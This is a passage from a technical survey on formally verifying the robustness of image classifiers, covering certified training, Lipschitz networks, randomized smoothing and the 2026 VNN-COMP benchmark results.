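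The competition has two benchmarks of this kind. The distribution-shift benchmark is the MNIST problem described earlier, in which a generative network learned to slant digits. Ladner and colleagues list 72 instances, each with 792 inputs, which corresponds to 784 pixels for the fixed original digit and eight numbers for the change.

In the cGAN benchmark, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and four other inputs control the rest of the scene. An attached network estimates the distance from the image, and the property requires this estimate to stay close to the requested distance. The verifier has only five inputs to divide, but the networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some contain vision transformers. A problem with few inputs can still be hard, because the bounds must pass through the whole generator before they reach the distance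 estimator.

As with the slanted digits, a proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Estornell and colleagues raise this objection against controllers verified with learned image models, since the learned set may leave out views that the real camera would record. In the extreme case, a generator that returns the same picture for every z would make any classifier provably robust on its region. A classifier could also be verified with a generator that draws only clean, well-lit vehicles, and the verdict would not show that other images were missing. Even if the generator can produce a given real photograph, the z that produces it may lie outside the chosen box.

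The generator may also produce distorted pictures that no camera would take. A counterexample of this kind is more evidence of a flaw in the generator than in the classifier.

Rotations and homographies depend on a model of the change too, but their formulas make it possible to see which effects they omit, whereas a generator's weights don't reveal which images it leaves out. Engineers can compare the generator's output with held-out photographs, but this tests only a finite sample, so the proof about the classifier may not cover images that the comparison missed.

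## Classifiers trained to be verifiable, and randomized smoothing

The verifiers described so far try to prove properties of a finished network. Researchers can also change the network, either by training it so that loose bounds are enough for a proof or by building it so that its scores cannot change quickly as the image changes. Randomized smoothing changes the classifier by taking a vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of the image, and gives a statistical guarantee about the result.

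### Why ordinary networks resist proof

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the seven-layer convolutional network CNN7 with many different methods. After adversarial training, it classified 88.67% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 72.41% were still classified correctly under a strong attack at L∞ radius 2/255. The verifier MN-BaB, given 1,000 seconds per image, failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten test images. The paper reports the certified accuracy as approximately zero.

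Ten failures are weak evidence for that figure, because they would not be surprising even if a quarter of all images could be proved robust. On CNN-B-Adv, the adversarially trained network from the section on splitting, α,β-CROWN proved about half of the test images robust. Still, the contrast with networks trained for verification is large. The same CNN7, trained with interval bounds, had a certified accuracy of 55.99% and an accuracy under attack of 56.10%, so almost every image that survived the attack was also proved robust.

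One cause is the large share of unstable neurons. The competition benchmark Relusplitter isolates their effect. Ladner and colleagues describe it as a tool that rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the network still computes the same function. This makes a property harder to verify without changing whether it is true. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on the network's weights as well as the function they compute.

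The other cause is that errors in the bounds accumulate. Mao and colleagues cite earlier findings that the error of interval bounds grows exponentially with network depth. Ordinary training does nothing to limit this growth, because its loss depends only on the scores of individual images.

### A loss made from interval bounds

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For an image with margins m_j against the rival classes j, this loss is

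log(1 + Σ e^(−m_j)).

Every term of the sum shrinks as its margin grows. For robustness, the loss should be low at the worst image in the region, but finding that image is as hard as verification. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, enclose the worst-case loss between two quantities that a program can compute:

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss.

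The adversarial loss is the loss at the image an attack finds, so it is at most the highest loss in the region. The verified loss is the value of the formula when each margin is replaced by a lower bound. Lower margins give a higher loss, so the verified loss is at least as high as the loss of any image in the region. If the verified loss is below log 2 ≈ 0.693, the sum in the formula is below 1, so every bound is positive and the image is proven robust.

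Interval bound propagation (IBP) training computes these lower bounds with intervals. In the original two-pixel network, the lowest true margin is 0.04 and the interval lower bound is −0.06, so the worst-case loss is 0.673 and the verified loss is 0.724.

To see how training affects the difference, we can write the second neuron as ReLU(d − b), where b is currently 0.1. On the square its output is at most 0.2 − b, so the interval bound on the margin is 0.04 − (0.2 − b) = b − 0.16. Raising b therefore lowers the verified loss. Once b exceeds 0.16, intervals alone prove the property, and at 0.2 the neuron is inactive on the whole square and hence stable. Changing b does not lower the adversarial loss, because the images with the lowest margin have d ≤ 0, where the second neuron is already inactive.

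This change can lower accuracy, because a neuron that is inactive throughout the square cannot help distinguish the images in it. Mao and colleagues found a similar effect in large networks, where training for certification produced sparser activations. CNN7 reached 91.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard training but only 67.49% with interval training at 2/255.

The intervals in an untrained network can become enormous, so interval training usually begins with a radius of zero and raises it over many passes through the data. Special starting weights keep the intervals from growing too much from layer to layer.

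Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks. Mao and colleagues attribute this to losses that are less smooth, sometimes discontinuous, and very sensitive to small changes in the weights. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the final scores. In Mao and colleagues' tests, it raised certified accuracy from 55.99% to 57.11% at 2/255 but lowered it from 35.28% to 32.59% at 8/255.

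The method extends to rotations and similar changes, where a region consists of many small pieces of the parameter range. Yang and colleagues pick a random angle at each training step and compute interval bounds for a small range around it, because including every piece in the loss would take too long. Over many steps, the random ranges cover the whole region. The loss also includes the ordinary loss at the chosen angle, with a weight that sets the balance between accuracy and provability.

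### Mixing in an adversarial loss

The verified loss often overstates the danger, and the adversarial loss understates it. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced, takes a weighted average:

loss = (1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × verified loss.

The name refers to multi-task learning, with resistance to attacks and provability as the two tasks. This α is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. At α = 0 the method is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is pure interval training. Raising α steadily lowers standard accuracy and usually makes the network easier to prove robust with simple bounds. The share of images that branch and bound can prove robust may rise at first and then fall, because a network that classifies fewer images correctly has fewer to prove robust.

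The best weight α depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found that α worked best near 0.5 for a radius of 8/255, and between 0.001 and 0.01 for 2/255. At the smaller radius, training can make the network only slightly easier to verify, because a good verifier can compensate. Their network for 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 51.35% with linear bounds alone and 63.24% with branch and bound. At 8/255, branch and bound raised certified accuracy only from 34.64% to 35.44%, so the result depended almost entirely on training.

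SABR, an earlier method, reaches a similar compromise by shrinking the region. It runs an attack, places a small box around the adversarial image it finds, and computes interval bounds for that box only. The loss may not account for worse images elsewhere in the region, but verification remains sound because a verifier checks the full region after training.

De Palma and colleagues found that the loss closest to the true worst case does not necessarily produce the best network, contrary to what developers of such methods had generally assumed. They used branch and bound to estimate the worst-case loss. The best results came from a loss that overestimated it at a perturbation radius of 2/255, and from one that underestimated it at 8/255. They conclude that the ability to adjust the balance matters more than the particular formula.

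### The certified networks of 2026

The certified-training benchmark of VNN-COMP 2026 uses the six networks trained with MTL-IBP from the large timeout test mentioned earlier. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, ran that test on all 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report the first three columns of figures below. The last column is the sum of the certified and timed-out shares.

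| Dataset and L∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Highest possible robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
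| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The 2,994 timeouts among the 60,000 checks used about 830 hours of computing and produced neither a proof nor a counterexample.

Certified accuracy counts only proven images, so a timeout lowers it as much as a counterexample does. But an image that times out may be robust and just need more time to prove, or it may have a counterexample that the attacks missed. Of the two CIFAR-10 networks for 2/255, the wide one has almost six points lower certified accuracy, but its share of images that were either proven robust or timed out is two points higher. These results therefore show which network is easier to verify, but not which is more robust.

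### How these figures compare

The next table compares the three standard-width networks with earlier ones trained with MTL-IBP. Each entry gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The third row gives results from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) for the settings that gave the paper's highest certified accuracy with MTL-IBP.

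| Source | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma and colleagues | 80.11% / 63.24% | 53.35% / 35.44% | 37.56% / 26.09% |
| Mao and colleagues | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark | 83.54% / 66.04% | 57.19% / 35.49% | 41.21% / 27.81% |

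The benchmark's network for 2/255 has higher standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255, its standard accuracy is higher and its certified accuracy is nearly identical. On TinyImageNet, it has higher standard accuracy than the 2026 network in the third row, but its certified accuracy is almost three points lower. Kaulen produced the last two rows with the same training library and verifier, so they are not independent checks of each other. The values in the first two rows are similar and were obtained with other verifiers.

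Comparing methods by a single pair of standard and certified accuracies can mislead, because a developer can nearly always trade some standard accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts, which contain the settings for which no other tested setting is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They ran 300 training trials per method and benchmark, and found that many older results came from poorly chosen settings. CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, gained nearly six points of standard accuracy over the best published results at 2/255.

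Their fronts also suggest that progress at 8/255 has nearly stopped. Well-tuned interval training, the oldest of the methods, reached a certified accuracy of 35.35% at this radius, slightly above their best MTL-IBP network. Retraining with different random seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, so none of the certified figures in the 8/255 column differ meaningfully.

All these results probably overstate performance on new images. Researchers commonly choose their settings using the test images. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice "clearly problematic" but followed it for comparability. When they chose settings on held-out training images instead, every front for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 got worse, though some of the drop could come from having fewer images to train on.

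They also cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds. The fronts stayed the same, and the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. Long limits help someone who needs a proof for a particular image but add little to a comparison of training methods.

### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A network is L-Lipschitz in the L2 norm if moving the image by a distance r never moves the vector of scores by more than L·r. The difference between two scores then changes by at most √2·L·r. If the smallest margin at an image is m, the label cannot change within the L2 radius

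m / (√2·L).

Once L is known, computing this certificate takes a single run of the network, with no search and no timeouts. The same L can be used for any new image, because it holds for the whole input space.

The usual way to bound L is to find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance, then multiply these factors together. ReLU never increases a distance, so the bound depends only on the weights. In the original two-pixel network, the first layer stretches distances by up to 2 and the last by up to 1, so L is at most 2. The margin at the centre is 0.04, which gives a certified radius of 0.04/2.83 ≈ 0.014. This network actually gives label A to every image, however far away. The certified radius is so much smaller because the calculation allows for changes that raise h2 without raising h1.

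For an ordinary deep network, the product of the layers' factors can be so large that the certificate is useless. Lipschitz-constrained networks avoid this by keeping the factors small. Some are trained with a penalty on large L. Others use only operations that preserve length, with weight matrices that act like rotations and a function that sorts pairs of values in place of ReLU. The constraint limits how sharply the network can distinguish similar images, which lowers standard accuracy here too.

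*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to full ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network reached a certified accuracy of about 35% at an L2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. Within that radius, one colour value can change by 36 brightness steps if no other value changes. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image, each changes by less than a tenth of a step.

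A similar constraint works for the L∞ norm. SortNet (2022) is the strongest such design in the comparison by De Palma and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its certified accuracy is 40.39%, about five points above the best network in the tables, and its standard accuracy is 54.84%. The plateau near 35% at this radius is therefore a limit of interval-based training on ReLU networks, which other architectures can exceed. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is only 56.94%. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, its certified accuracy at 1/255 is 9.54%, against 13.30% for the best of the mixed losses.

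### Randomized smoothing

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed the standard form of randomized smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method builds a smoothed classifier g from a base classifier f. To label an image, g makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. The base classifier can have any architecture, because the method uses only the labels f outputs.

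Let p be a lower bound on the probability that f gives the top label to a noisy copy. If p is above 0.5, the label of g cannot change within the L2 radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst possible base classifier. Suppose f changes its label at a flat boundary at distance t from the image. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label, so a noisy copy keeps its label with probability Φ(t/σ). Moving the image towards the boundary lowers this probability to one half at the boundary. Setting p = Φ(t/σ) and solving for t gives t = σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no classifier with the same p can lose its majority over a shorter distance.

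The two-pixel network with the tripled weight has such a flat boundary, the line x1 − x2 = 0.17, which is 0.17/√2 ≈ 0.120 from the centre of the square. With σ = 0.1, about 88.5% of the noisy copies of the central image keep label A, and the formula gives a certified radius of 0.1 × 1.20 = 0.120. For a curved boundary, the certified radius is usually shorter than the true one.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it. It takes the most frequent label from a small first sample, then counts how often f returns that label on a second, independent sample. A standard formula for proportions converts the count into a lower confidence bound on p. To certify with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9, about 9,090 of 10,000 copies must get the label. If the bound does not exceed 0.5, the method abstains.

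### A statistical certificate for a different classifier

A randomized smoothing certificate can be wrong because it relies on a finite sample. At 99.9% confidence, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius, so a test on 10,000 images could produce about ten false certificates. The method is therefore not sound by the definition used for verifiers. More samples or a stricter confidence level reduce the risk but cannot eliminate it.

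The certificate also applies only to g, not to the labels that f gives without noise. Suppose f misclassifies a tiny region of images at a distance of 0.01 from a photograph. Noisy copies of the photograph almost never fall in that region, so the vote hardly changes and g can still have a certified radius of 0.64. A verifier run on f would correctly return a counterexample. Adversarial examples often lie in such regions, which is why smoothing can help against them.

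The guarantee also assumes that the deployed system takes the vote. If an engineer certifies g but then runs f once per image to save time, the certificate does not cover the system in use. The vote also relies on a random sample, so its label can occasionally differ from the one that exact probabilities would give.

### ImageNet results and their cost

Smoothing scaled to full ImageNet much earlier than deterministic methods did. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% of their test images at an L2 radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by placing a ready-made denoising network and classifier in sequence. That is twice the share certified in the Lipschitz result above, at a radius about three and a half times as large. The comparison somewhat favors smoothing, because its certificates are statistical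 and the 2022 system used much larger pretrained models.

The number of samples limits the certified radius, even when every noisy copy gets the same label. At 99.9% confidence, the radius is at most 2.46σ with 1,000 copies and 3.81σ with 100,000. For σ = 0.5, these limits are 1.23 and 1.91, so a hundred times more computation raises the limit by about 55%.

More noise also extends the radius, but it obscures the image. In a 224 × 224 colour image with σ = 0.5, the noise vector has a typical L2 length of 194, about 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. The base classifier therefore has to be trained on noisy images or receive denoised ones, and a larger σ usually lowers its accuracy.

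Certification can take place in advance, but the vote in randomized smoothing adds computation to every prediction. Yang and colleagues cite methods that run the network up to 10,000 times per image. At 30 images a second, a camera would need up to 300,000 runs a second. A network trained for deterministic verification needs one run per image.

### L∞ regions in high dimension

A certificate for an L2 ball also covers every L∞ ball inside it, but in n dimensions the largest of these has a radius √n times smaller. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √n is 388. The L2 radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of only 0.0016, which is less than half a brightness step.

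Covering an L∞ radius of 8/255 would take an L2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, and the noise would hide most of the picture. Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise that certifies a fixed L∞ radius for every possible base classifier must grow with √n in nearly every pixel value.

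Results for interval training and smoothing are hard to compare because interval methods work on small images with L∞ regions, where each pixel may change independently, while smoothing works on large images with L2 regions. A high certified accuracy in one setting implies very little about accuracy in the other.

### Smoothing over transformations

The dimension of the image matters much less when the noise acts on the parameter of a transformation. For rotations, the smoothed classifier rotates the image by many random angles, classifies each result and returns the most common label. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and p is 0.9, the same formula suggests a certified range of 12.8 degrees in either direction, regardless of the number of pixels.

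The formula needs a correction for rotated images because it assumes that rotating an image by 5 degrees and then by 3 gives the same result as rotating it by 8. Interpolation makes the two results slightly different, so a valid certificate must also bound this difference, or the base classifier must tolerate it. Changes that combine exactly, such as adding brightness without clipping, do not have this problem.

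Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such methods scale to larger datasets than deterministic verifiers, but think that even a small chance of a false certificate may be unacceptable in a self-driving car. Whether it is acceptable depends partly on how that chance compares with the system's other risks. A false-certificate rate of 0.1% may matter less than the risk from an unmodelled shadow, although a deterministic proof would remove the risk of a false certificate.

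## What verifiers have solved on vision benchmarks

Researchers who train certifiable networks usually measure certified accuracy themselves, choosing their own test images and time limits. VNN-COMP instead runs many verifiers on the same problems, with the same time limits and on computers of equal cost.

### How the competition works

Researchers propose benchmarks for VNN-COMP each spring. Each proposal contains ONNX networks, VNN-LIB properties and a way to generate instances from a random seed, according to the contest's website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*. Kaulen and colleagues explain that teams fix their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final test sets. A team can therefore tune its tool to a known network but not to the particular images.

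The teams then vote on the proposals. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants want it scored, and the extended track if at least one does. Ladner and colleagues report that this produced 24 regular and six extended benchmarks in 2026. The time limits of all instances in a benchmark should add up to no more than six hours, which allows six instances of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes each. An "unsolved" instance is therefore one that a tool could not settle within minutes.

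The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon computers. Each team chooses one of three machines, two with a graphics processor and one with 64 virtual processor cores instead. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on the machine with the larger graphics memory, 24 GB. The organisers also measure how long each tool takes to start, which ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds in 2026, and adjust the time limits so that tools that start slowly are not at a disadvantage.

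A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample is marked wrong unless it supplies a valid one.

To combine the benchmarks, the organisers divide each tool's points by the highest number any tool achieved on that benchmark and multiply by 100, so every benchmark has the same weight regardless of how many instances it contains. A negative total counts as zero. For example, on a benchmark of 1,080 instances about sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones. Its total was 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270 points, so it received 0 out of 100 despite solving 89% of the instances.

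### The ranking in 2026

| Place | Tool | Score in the regular track | Instances solved, out of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |

The first three tools finished in the same order in the extended track. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN led Vibecheck by 65.4 points. More than half of that lead, 38.9 points, came from the traffic-sign benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22, a difference of only 14 instances. The 1,080 sentence-classifier instances did not affect the lead because both tools solved them all.

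Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the code from their instructions. They say they built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines published methods, such as zonotopes, star sets, optimised slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they describe as "maybe new". None of its answers in the regular track counted as wrong.

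The result suggests that a small team can now combine years of published techniques into a competitive verifier within months. It does not show that a beginner could, because Bak had already written the verifier nnenum and is one of the competition's organisers. He also proposed the VGG-16 benchmark and worked on two others.

### Results on image networks

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the main image benchmarks in the regular track. It leaves out the benchmarks on camera movement and generated images, whose input regions have only a few parameters. The time limits are averages per instance.

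| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Region | Time limit | Proven | Falsified | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | box around a test image | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | box around a test image | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | one pixel up to all pixels | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
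| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | L∞, 1/255 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Reduced YOLO | unclear | 8,112 | bounded changes to the image | 5 min | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | L∞, radius 1 to 15 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Certified training | not reported | CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet images | L∞, 1/255 to 8/255 | 6 min | 27 | 11 | 22 |
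| Fully connected networks (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | box around a test image | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |

Two of the sizes are uncertain because Ladner and colleagues give conflicting figures. Their overview lists 9,408 inputs for the TinyImageNet network, which corresponds to a colour image of 56 × 56 pixels, but the benchmark's description gives 64 × 64. For the single YOLO network, the overview lists 1 to 308 inputs and 22,000 to 37 million parameters. These numbers nearly match the entry for a benchmark on database software, so they are probably a copying error. The figure of 8,112 inputs follows from the description, which specifies colour images of 52 × 52 pixels.

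SuperSimple, the baseline without any splitting, found all 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100, 35 on TinyImageNet and all 11 in the certified-training set, but proved no instance in any of the three. On the YOLO network it proved eight instances, compared with α,β-CROWN's 66. As in the regular track as a whole, a simple attack finds most of the known counterexamples, but most proofs take more work.

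Other tools were far behind on some of these benchmarks. PyRAT, which finished third overall, proved 88 instances on CIFAR-100 and 75 on TinyImageNet. On the transformer benchmark, ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 instances, far more than any other tool. This reduced α,β-CROWN's score there to 61.5, because scores are relative to the tool with the most points.

### Why the percentages are not shares of all images

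α,β-CROWN proved 63.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances, but this does not mean that 63.5% of CIFAR-100 photographs are provably robust. The tool's developers proposed the benchmark themselves and first removed every image that plain CROWN could prove. About 18% of the remaining instances have known adversarial examples, which the developers kept so that a verifier with a tendency to call false properties proven might be caught. They filtered the TinyImageNet images in a similar way.

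For the transformers, one filter removed images for which a PGD attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example, and another removed images that a method like CROWN could easily prove. For each network, 100 of the remaining images were picked at random. The zero in the "falsified" column is therefore mostly a result of this selection and is weak evidence of how robust the transformers are.

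The share of all images that a verifier can prove robust depends on how many images the filters removed:

proven share = easy share + remaining share × success rate on the benchmark.

The 61.5% success rate on the benchmark could correspond to very different shares of all test images being proven robust. The two transformers misclassify about 40% of the unaltered test images, so suppose that an attack succeeds on half of all images, counting those already misclassified. If plain CROWN can prove 45% of all images robust, 5% remain for the benchmark, and the proven share is 45% + 5% × 0.615 ≈ 48%. If CROWN can prove only 5%, 45% remain, and the proven share is 5% + 45% × 0.615 ≈ 33%.

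The size of this effect is known for the certified-training benchmark. Konstantin Kaulen built it from the 60,000 problems of his timeout test, sorted by how long α,β-CROWN had taken. For each of the six networks, he drew two problems that took less than 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that timed out. Timeouts therefore make up 30% of the benchmark, compared with 5% of the original problems. On these networks, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the original problems but only 63% of the competition instances, partly because the competition had a shorter time limit.

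This selection also puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage in comparisons with other tools, because it includes many problems on which α,β-CROWN timed out but which might be easy for a verifier that works differently. α,β-CROWN still solved more of them than any other tool.

The traffic-sign instances come closest to a random sample of images. They use three unfiltered test images per network, but this gives only nine network-image pairs, each tested at five radii.

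### The 18 proofs for VGG-16

VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table. α,β-CROWN proved every VGG-16 instance, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The significance of these results depends on how many pixels can change and by how much.

*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists properties that allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to over 95,000 input values, about 63% of the image. Bak left out regions that cover the whole image because the competition's software for reading property files had trouble with them. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists regions of up to all 150,528 values, and Ladner and colleagues repeat this description for 2026. The 2026 benchmark still has "2022" in its name, and the 2026 report does not give the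 number of instances, out of 18, that allow changes to one pixel, to thousands or to all of them.

The difficulty of verification depends heavily on how many pixels can change. VGG-16 uses 3 × 3 filters, so changing one pixel of a 224 × 224 image affects only nine of the 50,176 positions in the first layer. Every other neuron in that layer keeps a fixed value, so the verifier has very little to bound. If all pixels can change, every position is affected.

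The descriptions for 2022 and 2026 do not give the radius. A proof for the whole image at 8/255 would be remarkable for a network that was not trained for verification, but one at a thousandth of a brightness step would be about as informative as a proof for the tiny camera movements in MetaRoom. The 18 proofs show that four verifiers can process a network with 138 million parameters and compute useful bounds on at least some regions. Without the radii, the proofs are not evidence that verifiers can prove a network this large robust to visible changes.

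In the extended track, a benchmark from Collins Aerospace has even larger inputs, with about 1.2 million values, which would fit a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels. Its network has 1.8 million parameters. Four tools found counterexamples for all six instances, so the results include no proofs for images of this size.

### Traffic signs and binarised networks

No tool proved any of the traffic-sign instances. The networks in these instances are binarised, meaning their weights or neuron outputs can only be 1 or −1. They need little memory and energy, which makes them attractive for cars. The best one classifies 96.45% of the German test signs correctly.

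Binarisation makes bounds much looser. If a ReLU neuron's input ranges from −0.01 to 0.01, its output ranges from 0 to 0.01, and halving the input range halves the output range. A binarised neuron applies the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so its output can be either value as long as the input range includes zero, however narrow that range is. Shrinking the input region therefore helps only by making neurons stable, which means their input ranges no longer include zero.

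Attacks have trouble too, because the sign function is flat everywhere except at the jump. Gradient-based attacks get no direction from it and have to use a smooth substitute. This may explain why α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT only one.

The 36 counterexamples come from at least eight of the nine pairs of network and image, because each pair appears at five radii and seven pairs could provide at most 35. The radii go up to 15, which is about 6% of the range from black to white if they count brightness steps, as the values suggest. These networks were not robust, despite their high accuracy on ordinary photographs of signs.

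### What robustness means for an object detector

A classifier gives the whole image one label, but a detector also has to locate objects. The competition's YOLO network outputs 25 numbers for each of its 845 candidate boxes, which give the box's position, the confidence that it contains an object, and the object's class. The robustness property requires that, for every image in the region, at least one box still detects the original object with confidence above a threshold.

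The box can differ from image to image. Suppose only two boxes are relevant and a perturbation t between −0.2 and 0.2 changes their confidences to 0.5 + t and 0.5 − t. With a threshold of 0.45, the property is true because one of the confidences is always at least 0.5. However, each box's confidence falls to 0.3 for some t, so a verifier that tries to prove the property for a single box fails.

Separate intervals fail too, because they don't capture the fact that the two confidences always add up to 1. For a classifier, by contrast, the correct class must score higher than every other class, so the verifier can compute a lower bound on each margin separately and prove the property if all the bounds are positive.

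The detector property also does not rule out every detection error. It allows the network to report objects that are not there, so a perturbation that makes a non-existent pedestrian appear would not violate it as long as the network still finds the original object. The property applies to the network's raw outputs, so the proof does not cover mistakes made when a complete detector later removes overlapping boxes.

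α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances, and Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each. The network is a simplified version of YOLOv2, in which the α,β-CROWN team replaced the main part with a much smaller network. YOLOv2 usually takes images of 416 × 416 pixels, which have 64 times as many values as the competition's images. The team also trained the network on adversarial examples and penalised large weights or activations (an L1 penalty), and both measures may make proofs easier.

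A second detector benchmark, CCTSDB-YOLO, has about 100,000 parameters and only two free inputs. Four tools solved all 39 instances, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the benchmark's property, so it is unclear what the 11 proofs guarantee.

### Progress since 2020

α,β-CROWN received the award for the highest score in 2021 (VNN-COMP (2021)) and also came first in 2025 and 2026. Its rivals have changed. In 2022, second and third place went to MN-BaB and VeriNet, as VNN-COMP announced on its website, and neither appears in the rankings for 2025 and 2026. NeuralSAT was second and PyRAT third in 2025.

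Total scores cannot measure progress, because they depend on the number of benchmarks and on the best tool's result on each. There were 25 benchmarks in 2025 and 30 in 2026. The organisers also raised the penalty for wrong answers after 2022 and, in 2025, stopped giving bonus points for speed. Benchmarks can also change while keeping the same name. For example, the CIFAR-100 set now uses only two of its four networks from 2022, and a new random seed can select different images.

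ACAS Xu, the most stable problem set, does not involve images. Its 45 small networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and it has ten properties and 186 instances in total. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some instances did not finish. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. Faster hardware explains part of the speedup. The networks have five inputs and 300 neurons each, so the improvement may not carry over to image classifiers.

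*Clip-and-Verify* gives the clearest comparison for images. From β-CROWN in 2021 to the best version in 2025, the number of proven properties rose by 10% on CIFAR-100 and 7% on TinyImageNet, on sets that leave out the easiest images. These gains suggest slow progress on hard instances, but they do not include the earlier move from CPUs to GPUs.

### Compared with vision models in use

DINOv3, an image model that Meta released in 2025, has up to 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG-16, which dates from 2014. The size gap between the models that verifiers have handled and the largest ones available is even wider for transformers.

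| | Transformers in the competition | ViT-Base (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 68,000 to 76,000 | 86 million |
| Image size | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
| Patches | 4 or 16 | 196 |
| Attention weights between patches, per head | 16 or 256 | 38,416 |
| Layers | 2 or 3 | 12 |

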